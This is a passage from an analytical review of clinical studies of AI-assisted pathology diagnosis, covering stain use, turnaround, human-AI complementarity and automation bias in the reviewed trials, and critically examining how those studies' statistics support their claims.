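In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade wasn't the one the software had proposed. Twice, the software proposed a higher grade than the pathologist's, but the final grade was lower. In another case, the grade changed even though the software had agreed with the pathologist. So a good part of the effect may come from the second opinions. Specialists often disagree about grade, and sending a random 37% of cases to a colleague would have changed some reports too. Such a comparison group would have shown how much the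 software adds by choosing which cases to check. Some of the changes at hospital B might also have happened without AI, through its routine second reports.

Changing a report doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Articulate Pro had no independent panel to judge the changes, because waiting for one would have delayed patients' results. The abstract's claim that the study "demonstrates AI can enhance diagnostic accuracy" therefore goes further than the evidence. The extra checks probably improved the reports on average, but nobody measured by how much.

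The study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), also lists changes in tumour length and in the number of cores with cancer as primary outcomes. The paper's main results on changed reports cover only diagnosis and grade. A UK government award paid for the study. Two of the authors worked for Paige, which helped design the study and write the paper but did not help analyse the data.

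### Fewer stains

The clearest change in Articulate Pro was in how often pathologists ordered immunohistochemistry.

| Hospital | Cases with extra stains, no AI | Cases with extra stains, concurrent AI | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 118 of 303 (39%) | 81 of 336 (24%) | 38% |
| B | 35 of 136 (26%) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 46% |
| C | 50 of 125 (40%) | 23 of 111 (21%) | 48% |

The paper's odds ratios of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33 make the fall in stain use look larger than it was. They adjust for changes in the mix of benign, ASAP and cancer cases between the two periods, but not for other differences between the patients. At hospital A, the share of patients whose MRI scan was in the most suspicious category rose from 41% to 50%. Large, obvious tumours probably need fewer stains, which could explain some of the fall there. Still, stain use fell at all three hospitals, which is unlikely to be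 a coincidence.

An earlier reader study by Eloy and colleagues had also found fewer stain requests with Paige's software. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* questions whether that result holds in practice. Every slide in the earlier study had needed a stain in the original diagnosis, the pathologists knew this, and they could look at the stains freely in the round without AI. Articulate Pro avoids those problems, but nobody stained the remaining cases to check whether the pathologists had been right to skip the stain.

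Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands had a safeguard against missed cancers. ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023) is the registry entry for both, CONFIDENT-P on prostate biopsies and CONFIDENT-B on lymph nodes. Pathologists alternated between periods with and without AI, and the main outcome was stain use per cancer found. If an AI-assisted pathologist saw no cancer on the standard slide, the laboratory stained the tissue anyway. This protected patients, but it also meant that the final diagnoses should be about equally accurate with and without AI, so neither trial could have shown that AI makes final reports more accurate.

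Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) describe CONFIDENT-P in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. Of its 82 patients, 64 had prostate cancer. Stain use per patient with cancer was 45% lower with AI (ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72).

However, the pathologists working without AI had to stain every prostate biopsy, because that was routine at Utrecht. Those working with AI could skip the stain when the cancer was obvious. The ratio therefore combines the effect of the software with the effect of dropping the staining rule. It implies that pathologists with AI still used stains for about 55% of the patients with cancer. At the three English hospitals, pathologists without AI could order stains as they saw fit, and they used them in 26% to 40% of all cases. Given the same choice, the Utrecht pathologists might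 have skipped as many stains without AI. A third group with that choice and no AI would have tested this. Paige part-funded the trial, and ASCO's *The CONFIDENT-P trial* lists one investigator with research funding from the company and another with an advisory role there.

CONFIDENT-B makes a fairer comparison because the same staining rule applied with and without AI. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) studied sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that fluid from a breast tumour reaches. Whether these nodes contain cancer helps determine treatment. Five breast specialists examined 190 specimens, 100 with Visiopharm software and 90 without. In both groups, the laboratory stained every specimen in which the specialists saw no cancer.

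Without AI, the pathologists needed the stain to find 15 of 34 specimens with metastases (44%). With AI, they needed it for 10 of 25 (40%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.91 (confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65), so the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the size of the metastases, van Dooijeweert and colleagues report a ratio of 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88), which is statistically significant.

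The adjustment is reasonable because large metastases are easy to see, and the AI group happened to have only four specimens with them, against 13 in the other group. But the main result depends on the adjustment, which isn't listed in the registry entry. That entry dates from May 2023, the month the trial's enrolment ended.

AI didn't reduce overall stain use in CONFIDENT-B, although stain use per metastasis found was lower in the AI group. The laboratory had to stain about 85% of specimens in the AI group, compared with about 79% in the other group, because more of the AI group's specimens were free of cancer.

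A pathologist who needs a stain to find a metastasis has missed it on the standard slide, so the trial did measure accuracy at the first look. Sensitivity before staining was 60% with AI and 56% without. The abstract's claim of "up to 30% improved sensitivity" refers to metastases smaller than two millimetres, of which pathologists found 8 of 10 with AI and 7 of 14 without. That difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.21).

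The software marked 18 of the 25 specimens with metastases in the AI group, three more than the pathologists using it found before staining. In one case, it had outlined a small metastasis in yellow and orange, its colours for low and medium suspicion, and the pathologist overlooked it. The average slide had about ten outlines, seven of them yellow, and a typical specimen had nine slides. A pathologist would therefore have had to check more than 90 outlines per specimen, nearly all of them false alarms. Staining revealed the metastasis, but a hospital that had stopped staining because it had the software would have missed it.

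### Time and money

Turnaround is the time from the specimen's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report, and most of it is waiting. At Articulate Pro's hospital A, average turnaround fell by 30.1 hours with concurrent AI, from about 163 hours (95% confidence interval for the fall, 19.5 to 40.7). It fell by 28.9 hours at hospital C and rose by 6.4 hours at hospital B, but either change could be due to chance. Hospital B times its reports for the regular meetings at which doctors plan treatment, so a faster diagnosis there does not necessarily mean an earlier report.

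Avoided stains explain little of the fall in turnaround at hospital A. Pathologists there ordered stains in about 15 fewer cases per 100, so even if each avoided stain saved two full days, the average would drop by only seven hours. The rest may come from pathologists signing cases out more quickly, since the part of the turnaround after laboratory work fell by 24.7 hours. All four pathologists there became faster, which could be due to AI, a lighter workload or better staffing in the later period. The paper nevertheless estimates that cutting turnaround by a day could save NHS patients 100,000 days of waiting a year, although only one of the three hospitals showed a clear reduction.

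The Utrecht trials got different results for reading time. In CONFIDENT-B, a researcher sat beside the pathologists and timed 27 specimens with a stopwatch. The average was 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without. Twenty-three of the 27 measurements were of the same pathologist, so the difference may reflect that person more than the AI. The pathologists also knew that a stain would follow if they saw nothing, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists might look more carefully without that backup. In CONFIDENT-P, the median time per slide was 139 seconds with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

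The savings were small in both trials. Flach and colleagues estimated savings of €1,700, from avoiding 34 stains at €50 each. The CONFIDENT-B estimate is about €3,000, at €25 per stain, but it excludes the price of the software, which Utrecht bought as part of a larger package. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that €1 to €3 per image would be a reasonable price, "easily outweighed" by the €25 saved on each omitted stain.

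That comparison is misleading because the hospital pays for every image but saves only on the stains it omits. The 100 specimens in the AI group produced about 945 slides. At €1 to €3 per slide, the software would have cost about €900 to €2,800, and the higher figure would use up nearly all of the saving.

Savings could be larger or smaller at other laboratories. Of 16 Dutch laboratories that answered a survey, 12 always stained lymph nodes before a pathologist had looked at the standard slides. Those 12 would have more stains to avoid, but they would also have to change the order of their work. The Articulate Pro researchers plan to publish a separate analysis of cost-effectiveness.

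### Agreement and the software's influence on grading

The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents Articulate Pro as evidence that AI could "improve and standardise" diagnosis. Standardising would mean that pathologists agree with one another more often. The study's pathologists graded a common set of cases at the start, with a kappa of 0.63, but the paper reports no repeat of the exercise with AI. It does compare the software's Grade Groups with those of unaided pathologists. At hospital B, the two agreed in 50 of 98 cancers (kappa 0.38) and were more than one group apart in 13.

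Pathologists who see a proposed grade before choosing their own may drift towards it. Eight of the study's 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end. Three agreed that the AI output might influence their grading, three disagreed and two were neutral. It is somewhat reassuring that the overall distribution of grades didn't differ significantly between the phase without AI and the concurrent phase at any of the hospitals.

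That is less reassuring than it sounds, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the second-read phase, 12 grades went up and seven went down. The numbers are also too small to rule out a modest shift. At hospital A, Grade Group 3 made up 23% of cancers without AI and 14% with concurrent AI. Five groups at three hospitals give 15 such comparisons, so one large difference could well be a fluke. But all 19 grade changes in the second-read phase also involved Grade Group 3, with 13 cancers moving out of it and six moving in. This pattern is worth checking in a larger study. If it is real, an independent panel would have to decide whether the new grades are better.

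The pathologists also valued slides with no flags. In the survey, they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function, and all eight agreed that it didn't generally miss suspicious areas. In the second-read phase, the software flagged nothing in 54 cases. The final diagnosis was ASAP in nine of them and cancer in two. That cancer rate is low, but not low enough to justify only a quick glance at unflagged cases. All eight said they would use the software in future, seven of them for every case.

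### Randomised trials under way

Neither Articulate Pro nor the Utrecht trials assigned cases to AI at random. In the PulmoFoundation trial, Guo and colleagues randomised only the order of reading, using archived cases. A trial could instead randomly assign patients, or weeks of a department's work, to AI and track how the diagnoses affect care.

Nanfang Hospital, where the PulmoFoundation trial took place, has registered several larger trials with ClinicalTrials.gov. The broadest is NCT07408167, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis* lists Nanfang as its sponsor. According to Syfrah's copy of the record (2026), the trial covers many diseases and aims for 2,060 participants at three hospitals, in Guangzhou, Chongqing and Zhengzhou. In this crossover trial, pathologists diagnose cases with and without a model's prediction. The main outcome is the AUC, and the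 secondary outcomes are time per case and confidence. The trial hadn't begun recruiting in February 2026, and the investigators expect the main data by the end of 2028.

The plan sets different goals for junior and senior pathologists. The investigators want to show that AI makes juniors more accurate and that it doesn't make seniors worse by more than a set margin. This fits the evidence that specialists have less to gain, but it means the trial could succeed even if AI doesn't help experienced pathologists.

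A stomach cancer trial, NCT07291362, has the same two goals. AI Analytics' *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement* gives a target of 1,000 participants, a start in November 2025 and main data by June 2027. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prospective pathology foundation models* describes a third Nanfang trial, which began collecting data in August 2025 and randomly assigns slides to the model alone, a pathologist alone or a pathologist with the model. A trial needs the model-only group to show whether the pathologist adds anything to the model.

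These trials should give much firmer estimates of accuracy than the hospital studies have. They are less suited to measuring the effect on treatment, because pathologists in a crossover trial diagnose each case both with and without AI, but the patient can receive only one report.

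## When a pathologist and a model together beat the better of the two

The assistance gain doesn't take account of how accurate the model is by itself. A pathologist can improve a lot with AI and still be less accurate than the AI alone, as happened in the PulmoFoundation trial (91.7% against about 97.7%). A pathologist and a model show complementarity only if together they are more accurate than the better of the two alone:

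complementarity = accuracy together − accuracy of the better one alone

Testing whether a pathologist and a model together beat the better of the two requires scores for the pathologist, the model, and the pair on the same cases, and studies often lack one of these. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compares a prostate program with the consensus of 11 unaided pathologists but has no score for pathologists using the program. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that researchers define effectiveness inconsistently. A claim that AI and clinicians "work better together" may therefore mean that the pair beat the better of the two, or only that it beat clinicians working alone.

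### Four kinds of case

Suppose a pathologist and a model diagnose the same 100 cases separately.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathologist right | 78 | 7 |
| Pathologist wrong | 12 | 3 |

The pathologist is right in 85 cases and the model in 90. Now the pathologist sees the model's answers and makes the final diagnosis. Let a be the share of the 12 cases in which the pathologist accepts the model's correction, and r the share of the 7 cases in which the pathologist rejects the model's wrong advice. Then

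joint accuracy = 78 + 7r + 12a

If a is 0.8, joint accuracy is (87.6 + 7r)%, so r has to be above 0.34 to beat the model's 90%. Even a pathologist who rejects none of the wrong advice gets 87.6%, compared with 85% alone. If r is below 0.34, the pathologist does better with the model than without it, but would do better still by copying its answer every time.

| How the pathologist uses the model | a | r | Joint accuracy |
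| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.5 |
| Switches as often as the PulmoFoundation readers did | 0.59 | 0.65 | 89.6 |
| Copies it | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Always picks the right side | 1 | 1 | 97 |

In 19 cases, only the pathologist or only the model is right, and the model is right in 12 of them. To beat the model alone, a pathologist working with it has to choose the correct answer in more than 12 of the 19 (63%). This gets harder as the model improves, because a better model is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

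The two also have to make their mistakes on different cases. If the pathologist had misread all ten cases that the model got wrong, the "only the pathologist right" cell would be empty, and the pair could at best match the model. The accuracies in the table therefore don't determine how much, if at all, the pair can improve on the model.

The formula assumes that the pathologist never abandons a right answer when the model agrees with it, and never finds the right answer when both were wrong. Neither is quite true. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, for example, the pathologist and the model might give different wrong answers, and the disagreement might lead the pathologist to order a stain that reveals the correct one. The formula also treats a and r as independent, although someone who readily accepts good advice will probably accept more bad advice too.

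It also counts every error equally. In the stomach-biopsy study, the software at its strictest setting made fewer errors than pathologists with AI because it raised no false alarms, but it missed a slightly larger share of cancers. A hospital that considers a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary stain might still prefer pathologists with AI.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to detecting fake hotel reviews. The analysis uses Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, so that results on different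 scales can be analysed together.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better one alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … on tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
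| … on tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. This was also true on average for tasks that involve choosing between set options, as diagnosis mostly does. Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks, with the same interface. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which is still below the AI's 73%. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which is better than either alone.

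Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, and people often stick with their own answer. That habit does much more harm when the AI's answers are usually better than theirs.

The average is a poor guide for any one laboratory because nearly all the variation between results (97.7%) reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the review found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The method slightly disadvantages the pair because, if a person and an AI are equally good, chance will raise one of their scores, and the pair is measured against the higher one.

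In a reply to the review, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) attribute its result to the design of the experiments. They reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that these typically had a single session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases. Only ten studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and without that feedback people can hardly learn when to distrust the AI.

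In the comparisons with such feedback, the pair scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while without it the pair scored below (g = −0.17), but either figure could be due to chance. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, though the 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Still, the effect of feedback would be easy to test in pathology, because a stain often settles a disagreement within days and a department could routinely show its pathologists how their disagreements with the software turned out.

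Newer syntheses haven't overturned the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Deferral, in which a model passes its uncertain cases to a pathologist, is another way to split the work.

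The update has limited relevance to pathology because it left out simple classifiers, and most diagnostic programs for slides are classifiers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform the better of them alone. The benefit was greater when clinicians saw the case and the AI output at the same time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model didn't always beat the model alone.

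### A rare kidney cancer

A reader study at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, released as a preprint, scored pathologists alone, the model alone and the two together. The 21 readers judged whether kidney tumours were fumarate hydratase-deficient renal cell carcinoma, a rare cancer whose cells lack a working version of one enzyme. Seven readers specialised in genitourinary pathology (the urinary tract and male reproductive organs), seven had other specialties and seven were residents still in training. Each read the same 30 cases with and without AI, two weeks apart, and half the cases were the rare cancer. In the AI readings, the screen showed the model's yes-or-no answer and a coloured map of the slide, but the readers didn't know how accurate the model was.

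The model was wrong on five of the 30 cases. The researchers sorted the 630 readings into four scenarios by whether the model and the unaided pathologist had each been right.

| Scenario | Readings | Pathologist right with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 367 | 331 (90%) |
| Only the model right | 158 | 91 (58%) |
| Only the pathologist right | 37 | 22 (59%) |
| Neither right | 68 | 8 (12%) |

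In total, the pathologists were right in 64.1% of readings without AI and 71.7% with it, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. The model alone got 25 out of 30 right (83.3%). Four of the 21 pathologists matched that score when they used the model, and none beat it.

The model may have been slightly better than that. The study's list of cases marks one prediction as wrong even though it matches the diagnosis beside it. If the error is in the marking and not in the listed prediction, the model was right on 26 cases and the pair fell further short of it.

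The four-cell formula predicts a joint accuracy of 76.2% from these values of a and r, which is 4.5 points too high. The main reason is in the top row of the table, which includes 36 readings where the pathologist was right without AI and the model was right too, but the pathologist gave the wrong answer with AI. The model's correct advice is unlikely to have caused these errors. Pathologists probably give different answers to the same hard slide on different days, as they did in the melanoma study. If so, some of the 91 apparent corrections would have happened without the model. The study calls the unaided reading the "initial diagnosis", but ten of the 21 pathologists did it after the reading with AI.

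The results by expertise are surprising.

| Median for each group | Genitourinary specialists | Other pathologists | Residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without AI | 60.0% | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy with AI | 76.7% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong answer of their own | 60.0% | 75.0% | 55.6% |
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The specialists gained most, but they had started well below the pathologists from other fields. With seven people in each group and 30 cases, that may be chance. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted right advice or ended up agreeing with wrong advice. The last row overstates the model's influence, as the similar figure did in the PulmoFoundation trial, because in 60 of the 75 readings that matched the model's error, the pathologist had been wrong without AI too.

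The "optimal decision rate" is the share of final answers that were right, so it measures accuracy with AI and doesn't isolate skill in using the software. The researchers rely partly on it to conclude that diagnostic skill and skill in using AI are separate. They found that pathologists who were more accurate without AI gained less from it (a correlation of −0.66), and that unaided accuracy had no significant correlation with the optimal decision rate (0.27).

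The two correlations are also nearly the same finding. If accuracy varies equally between pathologists with and without AI, and the correlation between the two accuracies is ρ, the correlation between unaided accuracy and the gain must be

−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

With ρ at 0.27, that is −0.60, close to the reported −0.66. With only 21 pathologists, the true value of ρ could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Short tests also weaken correlations, because luck affects each score. Skill at diagnosis and skill at using AI may well be different, but this study is only weak evidence that they are.

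The researchers divided the pathologists by their behaviour into 14 "receptive" and seven "resistant" readers. Both groups included specialists and residents.

| | Receptive | Resistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right advice (a) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 21 of 58 (36%) |
| Rejected wrong advice (r) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Accuracy without AI | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy with AI | 74.0% | 67.1% |

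Some of the contrast arises because the groups were defined by behaviour, but it still shows why a high a and a high r are hard to combine. The resistant readers were much better at keeping their right answers, but this helped them little because they had far more chances to accept a correction than to resist an error. If the model had been less accurate than the pathologists, the resistant readers would probably have done better than the other group.

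Pathologists who kept a correct answer despite wrong advice spent a median of 43 seconds on the case, compared with 27 seconds for those who abandoned it. This doesn't prove that slowing down would help pathologists keep correct answers, because the comparison includes only 37 readings and a pathologist may spend longer on a slide that has something on it to examine.

### What the pathologist adds

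These results are consistent both with the view that a pathologist who overrules a more accurate model mostly adds errors and with the view that the test sets leave out the work that pathologists do better than the model.

Evidence from outside pathology also supports the first view. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% by itself, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). In a radiology experiment that the same paper cites, AI predictions didn't improve average performance, because radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although the same thing in an image can easily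 mislead both a reader and a model.

People often know something the model doesn't, and the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several humans and several AIs did best on written cases. Berger and colleagues note that a person and a model together are often more accurate than the better of the two alone when a statistical rule combines their independent answers. They lose this advantage when the person has to decide, case by case, whether to trust their own answer or the model's.

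The first reason to involve a pathologist is that the tests are narrow. Readers in the kidney study had to answer yes or no about one cancer, whereas a pathologist with a new kidney tumour has to consider all the others too. Models do worse when there are many possible answers. The Digital Pathology Podcast discusses a benchmark of 300 cases covering 130 diagnoses, in which an AI assistant built for pathology reached expert level in four of six tasks. None of the models tested reached that level for rare cancers, and they were poor at expressing uncertainty about ambiguous cases.

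*Why Foundation Models in Pathology Are Failing* (2025) cites a test in which leading foundation models had to identify which of 117 cancer subtypes a slide showed, using the five slides they rated most similar. The average F1 score was only about 40% to 42%, far below the near-perfect scores the models get when choosing between two diagnoses. They had no training for this task and would surely do better with some.

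A fairly small share of cases outside the model's coverage could put the pair ahead. Suppose a model beats the pair by six points on the diagnoses it covers, as in the PulmoFoundation trial. Suppose also that it is always wrong on other diagnoses, while pathologists using it are right 70% of the time. The pair would overtake the model once those other diagnoses made up about 8% of cases. That share is plausible, since ASAP, for which Paige Prostate has no category, made up a similar share of cases at one Articulate Pro hospital.

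Reader studies that withhold the patient's history and extra stains also favour the model, which was built to work from the slide alone. But developers can give a model the history and stains too, and the extra information may not always lead a pathologist to a better answer. A fair test would score the pathologist, the model and the two together on cases as they arrive, with the usual stains and clinical information.

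For a narrow question on which the model has beaten the local pathologists, the evidence suggests that extra human judgement is more likely to lower accuracy than raise it. For the full range of cases in a department, it is more plausible that the pair would beat the better of the two, though the support for this is mostly that models do badly on long lists of diagnoses, rather than any measurement of the pair doing better. A hospital that isn't allowed to report cases by model alone has a simpler decision, because it can benefit from a model that makes its pathologists more accurate even if the model would have been more accurate without them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the comparison with people alone as useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

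## How pathologists respond when the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of doing one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a pathologist acts on wrong output, for example by reporting the software's incorrect grade. In an error of omission, the pathologist overlooks something, such as a small tumour, because the software did not flag the slide. Researchers mostly measure errors of commission, by counting negative consultations, in which a reader changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after incorrect AI advice.

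Anchoring is one response that is easy to confuse with automation bias. It is a shift towards a displayed figure, whether or not that figure is right, so it can make an estimate better or worse. For example, a pathologist might estimate by eye that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, see that the software shows 40%, and settle on 30%.

False confirmation happens when the software makes the same error as the pathologist. If both estimate a share at 40% when it is really 20%, their agreement gives the pathologist less reason to look again. This isn't a negative consultation, because the pathologist had no correct judgement to lose.

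Trust in the software can also be justified. If its figures have usually been closer to the truth than the pathologist's own, moving towards 40% is sensible even if it is a mistake this time. A negative consultation therefore shows that a correct answer was lost, but not that the pathologist was unwise to trust the software.

### An experiment with 28 experts

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied these effects in estimates of tumour cell percentage. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests because a test can miss a mutation, and give false reassurance, if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

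The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who works with pathology samples. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage in 20 image patches of breast and colorectal cancer, first without AI and then with it two weeks later. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

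In the AI round, the screen showed the model's percentage and examples of the cells it had classified with the highest confidence. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked each cell as tumour or non-tumour. The researchers used a real model's predictions instead of inventing them, so the mistakes were realistic. They had trained the model on only one of the three public collections that supplied the images. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

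With AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant had switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times.

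So the estimates got closer to the truth on average, but these moves reduced the number of correct answers by a net nine. Three hypothetical images show how both can happen. In each, the participant ends up halfway between their own estimate and the AI's.

| True share | Own estimate | AI's figure | Final estimate | Error before and after | Side of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 10% | 42% | 26% | 12, then 4 | Right, then wrong |
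| 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20, then 10 | Right both times |
| 70% | 90% | 74% | 82% | 20, then 12 | Right both times |

The average error halves, from 17.3 to 8.7 points, but the number of correct answers drops from three to two. Most of the improvement in an average can come from estimates that were never near the cutoff.

In the experiment, the 38 lost answers were off by 23.6 points on average, about twice the error of the other assisted estimates. Many were therefore badly wrong, not just on the wrong side of a cutoff that might be different for another genetic test. The first row makes the lost answers look more harmless than they were, because its final estimate is closer to the truth than the original one.

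### What the 7% rate measures

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported these counts and gave an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 estimates). The 560 include every estimate for which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. None of these could become a negative consultation, so the rate is a poor measure of how pathologists respond to wrong advice.

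A more useful rate would be the 38 divided by the number of readings in which the AI was wrong and the participant had been right without it. That number depends on how many of the 20 AI figures fell on the wrong side of 25%. Each such figure meant 28 readings with wrong advice, one per participant. The table assumes that participants were right without AI in 75% of those readings.

| AI figures on the wrong side | Readings with wrong advice | Participant right without AI | Share lost |
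| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 20 | 84 | 63 | 60% |
| 5 of 20 | 140 | 105 | 36% |
| 10 of 20 | 280 | 210 | 18% |

The 38 lost answers could thus mean that participants usually gave in to wrong advice or that they usually resisted it. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, Casu (2026) misreads the result as 7 in every 100 cases in which the pathologist had first been right. The true figure must be higher.

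Other experiments show how much the rate of correct answers lost after wrong advice depends on the denominator. In the PulmoFoundation trial, Guo and colleagues recorded 12 such losses, which were 0.2% of all assisted readings but 35% of the 34 in which only the pathologist had been right. In the Seoul kidney study, the two rates were 2.4% and 41%. Rosbach and colleagues are reassured that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that a 2012 review found in other medical fields, but this agreement means little unless the software in those studies was wrong about as often as in theirs.

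The count of 38 could include changes the software didn't cause, because pathologists also change their answers without advice. Suppose the true share in an image is 30%, and a pathologist's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 31% of the estimates will wrongly fall below 25%. If the pathologist reads the image twice without AI, the first answer will be right and the second wrong about 21% of the time. If the software had shown 20% during the second reading, each of those changes would have counted as a negative consultation, even if the pathologist never looked at the figure.

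Every participant read the images first without AI and then with it, and nobody read them twice without it. Some of the 38 lost answers, and some of the 29 corrections, must therefore be changes that participants would have made on a second reading even without AI. Having seen the images before may also have helped them in the AI round. A second group that read the images twice without AI would have addressed both problems.

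### How far a displayed figure pulls an estimate

Researchers measure anchoring with the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the reader's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist starts at 20%, sees 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A pathologist who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who copies it has a weight of 1. The weight is negative if the pathologist moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals the initial estimate.

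To avoid such values, Rosbach and colleagues mainly used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Its average was 0.51. This version ignores the direction of a change, so wavering can look like reliance on AI. If the pathologist in the example drops from 20% to 10%, away from the advice, the first formula gives −0.5 but the second gives 0.25, as if they had moved towards it. If the advice equals the initial estimate, any change gives exactly 0.5.

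The researchers also fitted a regression, which estimates how well the initial estimate and the AI's figure together predict the final one:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure

They repeated it for several subsets of the data.

| Estimates included | Weight of own estimate | Weight of AI's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
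| 10-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than own estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than own estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

In the regression, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as participants' own first estimates, and a weight of 0.30 even when it was worse than theirs. These weights may overstate how much participants relied on the AI. A pathologist's second estimate and the AI's figure both tend to be near the truth, so each helps to predict the other, and the AI's weight could be positive even if nobody looked at its figure.

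An invented example shows the size of this effect. Assume the true shares vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the pathologist and the AI both make errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The pathologist's errors in two unaided readings have a correlation of 0.5, and the AI's errors are unrelated to them. If the pathologist ignored the AI, the regression would still give the AI's figure a weight of 0.21. If the pathologist gave the AI a weight of 0.29, the regression would estimate it as 0.44.

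The last two rows of the table have the same weakness. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that participants partly recognised poor advice. But sorting the estimates by whether the AI was closer to the truth would produce a similar contrast even if participants had ignored the AI's advice, because their second estimates also tended towards the truth.

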